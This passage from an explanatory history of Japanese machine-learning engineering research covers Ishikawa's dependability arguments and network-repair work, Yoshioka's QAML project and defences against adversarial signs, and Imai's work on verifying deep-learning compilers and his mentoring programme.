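It also applies only to one version of the model. In another example on the poster, developers add artificially varied images to the training data. Overall accuracy rises from 78 to 82 percent, but checking each attribute shows that the weak areas have moved and become more numerous. An argument that covered fog for the old model might now need a claim about red cars. Someone who looked only at overall accuracy would see an improvement and might leave the argument unchanged.

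A change in the environment can also invalidate the argument, even if the model stays the same. Suppose the recogniser fails on 1 percent of foggy images and 0.1 percent of others. If fog makes up 2 percent of driving, the overall failure rate is about 0.12 percent. In a valley where fog makes up 10 percent, it is 0.19 percent, which is over 50 percent higher. The separate rates for foggy and other images still hold, but the original overall rate is too low. Operators therefore have to keep measuring how often each situation occurs and look for cases that fit none of the known situations.

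When monitoring a system, operators can easily count foggy images because somebody thought of fog, but a hazard that nobody has thought of may first show up as an accident. The method still makes the remaining doubts visible and gives someone the job of reviewing them, unlike a certificate issued once before launch. In 2019 Matsuno, Ishikawa and Tokumoto combined continuously updated arguments with attribute-labelled tests in *Tackling Uncertainty in Safety Assurance for Machine Learning*.

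### Guidelines for AI products

Ishikawa also worked on guidelines from the Consortium of Quality Assurance for Artificial-Intelligence-based Products and Services (QA4AI), a Japanese body that first published them in May 2019. *Guidelines for Quality Assurance of Machine Learning-based Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the English paper about them, won a best paper award at a software engineering conference, according to his laboratory's publication list. Its eleven authors include Ishikawa, Tokumoto and Hideto Ogawa of Hitachi, who also spoke at the Nara workshop. The names are listed alphabetically, so the order does not show how much of the work Ishikawa did.

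The guidelines group questions about quality under five headings:

- Data integrity concerns whether the data are sufficient, representative and properly separated into training and test sets.
- Model robustness covers accuracy and how well the model copes with inputs that differ from its training data.
- System quality concerns the whole product, including how far it contains the damage when the model is wrong.
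- Process agility is the team's ability to improve the product in short cycles and respond to problems.
- Customer expectation covers how much the customer expects, and whether they understand that the product will make mistakes.

A developer works through the questions and compares the answers with what the customer expects. For example, the developer of the recogniser might find that the data contain few foggy images, that the model performs poorly in fog, and that the customer expects the car to drive in all weather. The developer can then collect more foggy images, add a rule that slows the car when visibility is poor, or persuade the customer to accept a narrower use. Quality schemes don't usually include customer expectations, but their inclusion here follows from the survey, where decisions with customers were the main worry. The guidelines record what experienced engineers consider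 sensible, and it would take a separate study to show that products made with them fail less often.

### Avoidable collisions and repaired networks

Ishikawa's later research focused more on searching for failures. A test of a driving system can easily produce a collision that no driver could have prevented, for instance when another car swerves into its path at the last moment, and developers learn little from it. With Alessandro Calò, Paolo Arcaini and others, he looked for avoidable collisions, meaning those the same system would have avoided with different settings. A 2020 poster describes this work. It comes from the ERATO project, a JST-funded programme on the design of physical systems, where Ishikawa led a group. The team tested a path planner, the part of a driving system that chooses the route around obstacles, while a company was still developing it.

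They used a genetic algorithm to search for collisions that a small change in the planner's settings would prevent. The algorithm starts with a varied set of candidates, scores them in simulation, keeps the best, and combines and alters those to make the next set. Each result gives engineers a specific situation and a setting that handles it. The team then extended the search to several collisions at once, since a setting that prevents one crash may cause another. They also studied a planner that adjusts its settings to its surroundings. The findings depend on the simulator, and a search that finds no avoidable collision does not prove that none exists.

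This also tested the whole system, as Ishikawa and Tokumoto had recommended in 2019. They had pointed out that failing to recognise a distant car need not cause a crash. Looking for every recognition error would never end, so testers should concentrate on errors that lead to danger.

A failure in a neural network is harder to correct than one in an ordinary program. Developers usually retrain the network with more examples of the failure, but this may cause regressions, which are errors in cases the old version handled correctly. In *NeuRecover* (2022), Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues, including Ishikawa, tried to avoid regressions by changing only a few of the network's parameters. Their tool uses the network's training history to choose which parameters to change, then searches for better values.

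They tested the tool on three datasets. It often caused less than a quarter as many regressions as an existing repair method, and in some cases a tenth as many. When they used it to correct a specific type of failure, regressions stayed below 2 percent, in many cases a tenth of what retraining caused. That is a considerable improvement for someone who has spent months checking a model, but 2 percent of 10,000 previously correct cases is still 200 new errors. After such a repair, the team would have to review its fog claim and the division around it.

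Ishikawa went on to lead JST's *Engineerable AI Techniques for Practical Applications of High-Quality Machine Learning-based Systems*, a project with five universities and the National Cancer Center. It addresses rare situations and performance limits that developers cannot easily understand or fix. His laboratory's 2025 work includes a method for repairing networks used in safety-critical systems to label every part of an image, and a study of whether image generators can help find a model's weaknesses. That year, he and Ichiro Hasuo also edited the book *Safety Assurance under Uncertainties*.

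### From trained components to foundation models

In October 2019 Ishikawa, Maruyama and SEMLA's co-founder Foutse Khomh held an invitation-only Shonan Meeting, *Software Engineering for Machine Learning Systems*, for software engineers and machine learning experts at Shonan Village Center, south of Tokyo. The programme included statements from industry and an afternoon of group discussions. The organisers' examples of what could go wrong included MiDAS, a 47-million-dollar automated data system in the US state of Michigan that had harmed people.

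In November 2025 Ishikawa co-organised another Shonan meeting, on engineering trustworthy foundation models, according to NII's record of his activities. A foundation model is a large model that its developer trains on very broad data and others adapt to many tasks, often just by giving it written instructions. In 2018 Ishikawa mostly discussed models that a team trained for one purpose, so some of his earlier ideas apply to foundation models better than others.

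His point about contracts is weaker now. A customer can try an existing foundation model on some of its own cases before signing anything, so the two sides can get a first idea of accuracy without building a system. His warning about trials still applies, because those cases may be easier or tidier than later ones. Written rules still work in almost the same way. For example, a company can let a model prepare payments while ordinary code blocks any above a fixed amount.

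Metamorphic testing may be even more useful than before, since many requests to a foundation model have no single correct answer. A tester can ask the same question in different words and check that the answers agree.

The dependability argument is harder to write for a general model, because people use it for tasks that its developers never considered, whereas a team can at least begin to list the weather conditions that a car will meet. The supplier may also replace the model while the customer's product stays the same, and the weak areas may move, as they did between the 78 and 82 percent versions of the recogniser. Customers then need the continuous review that Ishikawa and Matsuno proposed, although they may not know what has changed. They cannot use *NeuRecover*'s repair method unless they can download the model, because the method requires access to the parameters.

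## Nobukazu Yoshioka, Takeo Imai and other organisers, 2018 to 2026

Most of Ishikawa's methods apply once a team has decided what its trained model should do. Yoshioka also worked on how to make that decision, and on how to protect a model from people who want it to fail. Imai worked on a problem that arises after training, when a compiler turns the model into code for a particular device.

Yoshioka and Imai were among MLSE's organisers from the beginning. With Ishikawa and Maruyama, they proposed the session on machine learning engineering at the January 2018 winter workshop. In their abstract, Ishikawa, Imai and colleagues (2018) wrote that conventional software engineering hardly worked at all for machine learning. The practitioners who answered MLSE's survey that summer were less categorical. Even for testing, only 40 percent thought fundamentally new ideas were needed.

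### Joining rules and statistics

Yoshioka's JST project, known as QAML, had two formal partners. Its wider network included 18 people from industry and 16 from six academic institutions by 2019, according to the QAML poster. Four teams worked on requirements and design, testing and verification, research strategy, and spreading the results. Naoshi Uchihira of the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (JAIST) and Hironori Washizaki of Waseda University helped Yoshioka and Ishikawa lead the teams.

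The project aimed to combine deductive software engineering with statistical learning. JST's *Value Creation by Reliable Machine Learning-based Systems* lists "integration of statistical theory into specification" among its goals. For example, a statistical specification might require a delivery vehicle to detect 99 percent of pedestrians within 20 metres in daylight, whereas a conventional one might require it to detect every pedestrian, which no trained model can be guaranteed to do.

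Engineers can then reason from that number. If a second sensor also misses 1 percent of pedestrians, and the two fail independently, both will miss the same person once in 10,000 cases. But if low sun blinds both sensors, the true figure could be close to one in 100. Engineers can do this arithmetic by deduction, but they need data to find out whether the failures are independent.

Another goal was to link the life cycle of the model to that of the system around it. If a company retrains the vehicle's model every month but reviews its safety design only once a year, the design may depend on an outdated detection rate.

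The team proposed ways to record unknowns in the requirements, such as how accurately a model would recognise things. They also suggested starting with a low-risk, easy-to-learn service. A vehicle might first work inside a factory, then around a company's site, and finally on public roads. Each stage lets the company earn something and learn before the risk rises. But each stage produces different data, so the company would have to collect new evidence every time.

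In February 2019 the project interviewed two companies that built machine-learning systems and two that commissioned them. Each judged its data and models case by case, and the researchers concluded that the industry needed common standards. Handing over a trained system was also difficult, because there were no adequate guidelines on what to keep for later maintenance or how to keep it. In ordinary software projects, developers keep design documents and test data in an agreed form. Four companies are too few to represent the industry, but their experience may help explain why so many survey respondents expected long-term maintenance to become more important.

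The project's early output was the interviews, these requirements methods, and the labelled tests and dependability arguments that Ishikawa developed with others. JST describes the project's aims but reports no results, and the poster includes no trial showing that products made with the methods failed less often. In September 2020 Uchihira and others from JAIST, with a co-author from the forecasting company Weathernews, reviewed the problems companies faced. Okuda, Ishitani and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Exploitation Patterns and systematization of issues for Machine Learning Systems* that planning and development still depended mainly on experience. So two years after JST selected QAML, at least one of its partners didn't consider the methodology settled.

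### From a missed pedestrian to a slower car

Yoshioka continued this work with Washizaki's group at Waseda. In the Software Quality Journal in 2024, Jati Husen, Washizaki, Yoshioka and colleagues described a way to model a machine-learning system from several linked views. Each view has its own diagram, including ones for the business purpose, the system's structure, its safety and the trained model. Shared definitions connect the diagrams, and a link to the training software brings in measured results. The method is meant to stop the people who train a model from improving a score that no longer matches what the business or the safety engineers need.

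Suppose a car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour must detect at least 95 percent of pedestrians at dusk in time to stop. If it takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 37 metres to stop. In a test, the model detects only 88 percent of pedestrians at that distance, so the car does not meet the requirement.

The developers could train the model again. With linked views, they can also trace the failed requirement back to the safety goal it serves, which is to stop before hitting anyone. That goal depends on speed as well as recognition. At 40 kilometres per hour, the same car stops in about 20 metres. If the model detects 97 percent of pedestrians at 20 metres, limiting the car to 40 kilometres per hour at dusk meets the requirement without changing the model. The business view then has to show that evening trips will take longer, and the company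 can decide whether it still wants to offer them.

The links help only if people keep them correct. If nobody has recorded that the required detection distance depends on speed, the diagrams won't lead anyone to the slower car. Someone also has to update them after each change, which takes time that a small team may not have.

The researchers also tested their framework in a controlled experiment. Such a test provides stronger evidence when more people take part. For example, five of six people using the framework might find the cause of a problem, compared with three of seven people without it. If the framework made no difference, chance alone would still produce a gap at least that large in its favour about 18 percent of the time. With groups that small, only a very large effect would stand out clearly. A short exercise also can't show whether a company would keep its diagrams up to date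 for several years.

### Attackers choose the difficult cases

Yoshioka wrote the article on security and privacy for the Information Processing Society's January 2019 special issue. According to Nogayama and Maruyama's introduction, the article discusses how the uncertainty that machine learning brings into a system can make misuse possible, and what designers can do about it.

Passing 3,000 independent test cases puts a road-sign recogniser's failure rate below about 0.1 percent, but only if future signs resemble the test signs. An attacker looks for signs that don't. A failure that would occur once in a million ordinary trips can occur every time if someone knows how to cause it.

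QAML's plan had three lines of defence. They were to detect malicious changes to training or sensor data automatically, to remove weaknesses from the model itself, and to combine the model with ordinary programs so that the system would remain safe when the model was wrong. For example, a car could compare each sign it reads with a map and slow down when the two don't match. The designers would still have to consider what happens when the map is out of date, or when the same attacker can alter both the sign and the map.

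These defences protect different parts of the system, so a risk analysis has to start with which parts an attacker could reach. Checking the training data won't catch a sign that someone alters after the car is on the road. Comparing the sign with a map may catch it, but that won't reveal tampered training data until the model misreads a sign.

For the second line of defence, researchers already had methods stronger than sampling. Ishikawa and Tokumoto described some that use mathematical analysis to check every change to an image within a stated range. The analysis either proves that none of these changes alters the model's answer or finds one that does. But a proof covers only the chosen image and the stated range, so it does not rule out errors on other images or after a larger change, such as a sticker across half the sign.

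Ishikawa and Tokumoto also identified a gap that affects the third line. Researchers had evaluated almost all the new testing methods on systems with a single trained model, usually an image classifier. Many real products combine several models, or a model with written rules, and methods for assuring such combinations were less developed. Yoshioka's fail-safe design and Ishikawa's advice to protect critical functions with rules both involve such combinations. The designs that MLSE's leaders recommended were therefore among the hardest to test with the methods available in 2019.

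### When a compiled model counts as the same model

At the 2018 workshop in Nara, Imai gave a talk called "Toward New Definitions of Equivalence in Verifying Deep Learning Compilers". A team may test a model on a large computer and then use a compiler to adapt it to the chip in a small camera. The compiler often rearranges the model's calculations to make them faster. The summary by Ishikawa and colleagues gives the talk's title but not the definitions Imai proposed.

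Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it works from left to right, 1.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding the last number gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total of 1.008 rounds to 1.01. In ordinary arithmetic, both orders give 1.008. A deep network performs millions of such operations, and a compiler may also store the numbers with fewer digits to save memory.

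A strict definition would require the compiled model to produce exactly the same digits as the original, which would reject many harmless translations. A looser one would allow each output to differ by a small amount, but that could still change the model's answer. For example, if the original scores "pedestrian" at 0.501 and "shadow" at 0.499, and rounding reverses the two, each score moves by only 0.002 but the car's model now chooses "shadow" instead of "pedestrian".

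A third definition would require the same final label. If no score moves by more than e, the label cannot change when the leading score is ahead by more than 2e, because the leading score can fall by at most e and any other can rise by at most e. In the example, e is 0.002 and the lead was only 0.002, not more than the required 0.004, so the label could change. A compiler's developers could use this rule to find the inputs that need a closer look.

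The loosest requirement would be equal accuracy on a test set, but this can hide a real change. Two models that each get 10 of 1,000 images wrong are both 99 percent accurate, yet they can disagree on as many as 20 images, and the compiled model's mistakes might all involve pedestrians in fog.

Checking a translation is easier than checking the original model in one respect, because testers can compare its outputs with the original's. Ishikawa and Tokumoto described a similar technique, in which testers run two implementations of the same function and search for inputs where their outputs differ most, without having to label the images first.

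This means evidence about the original model can be applied to the compiled one. Whenever the compiled model fails, either the original also fails or the two disagree, so the compiled model's failure rate can't exceed the original's failure rate plus the rate of disagreement. If 3,000 labelled cases put the original's failure rate below 0.1 percent, and 60,000 unlabelled cases without a disagreement put the disagreement rate below 0.005 percent, the compiled model's failure rate is below 0.105 percent. Each bound has 95 percent confidence, so the combined result has at least 90 percent. The cases must again resemble actual use.

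### How the organisers divided the work

For MLSE, Imai also wrote about development and operation with Mitsuhisa Ota in IPSJ Magazine's 2019 special issue, "Machine learning engineering". Maruyama edited the issue with Takahide Nogayama of IBM Japan. They did not state in their introduction which contributors sat on the steering committee.

In the opening article, Maruyama surveyed the problems where machine learning meets software engineering and argued for an organised body of engineering knowledge. Imai and Ota explained the procedures, tools and algorithms needed in each phase of a project, from proposal through development to operation. Yosuke Motohashi described what a project manager should check to keep a project out of trouble and how a company should organise the people involved. Ishikawa and Tokumoto wrote about testing, and Yoshioka wrote about security.

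The remaining author, Takeo Igarashi of the University of Tokyo, considered the people who supply the data, adjust the training and use the result. He pointed out that people with a practical problem normally have to create their training data, which machine learning researchers usually treat as given. He reported a study of EyePatch, a tool for building image recognisers. People who watched the results as they added examples built better recognisers than people who chose all their examples at the start, even with the same number of examples. They had probably learned which examples would help most.

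Some of his other cases complicate Maruyama's view that developers must put numbers on what they want. In one experiment, people trained a simulated robot by rewarding its actions. The algorithm used each reward as a rating of what the robot had just done, but people also used rewards to indicate what it should do next, and they praised more than they punished. An algorithm may therefore not use a number the way the person who entered it intended.

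Igarashi described a tool called ManiMatrix that lets people state a preference more directly. It displays a table of how often the model mistakes each category for another. A user who wants fewer pedestrians classified as shadows reduces that entry, and the software adjusts the model's settings to match as closely as it can. The user can then see whether more shadows are classified as pedestrians and decide whether that is acceptable. This lets a customer who knows nothing about training algorithms help choose the trade-off.

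He also warned that a model can become harder to use as it improves, because people learn what to expect from it. If software that converts typed Japanese syllables into characters suddenly changes the order of its suggestions, a fast typist may pick the wrong one. Measuring overall accuracy would not reveal this problem, and frequent retraining could make it worse. Ishikawa and others recommended continuous updates because the world changes, so a team also has to consider how quickly its users can adapt.

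### Helping authors reach international conferences

By 2022 Imai was also trying to increase the field's research output in Japan. That April he announced MLSE Early Birds, a mentoring event for papers on machine-learning applications. Kobayashi and Imai list software engineering, programming languages and computer systems as the target fields, and also include conferences that combine these with machine learning.

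Authors could submit a paper at any stage of completion by 19 May, and several mentors would return comments by 23 June. The mentors would not accept or reject the paper, and MLSE would not publish it. Instead of submitting a paper, or as well, researchers could give a 15-minute talk at the summer camp, which ran from 30 June to 2 July. A discussion of what the work needed for a conference to accept it would follow, lasting up to 30 minutes.

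Thirteen mentors had agreed to take part when Imai sent the announcement: four for software engineering, including Ishikawa and Tokumoto, four for machine learning, three for programming languages and two for computer systems. Authors could therefore learn what reviewers outside their usual field would expect. That was useful for a group whose first international workshop had received only three papers and found little agreement among its participants. The announcement gives no target for accepted papers, and it came before the event, so it doesn't show how many authors succeeded.
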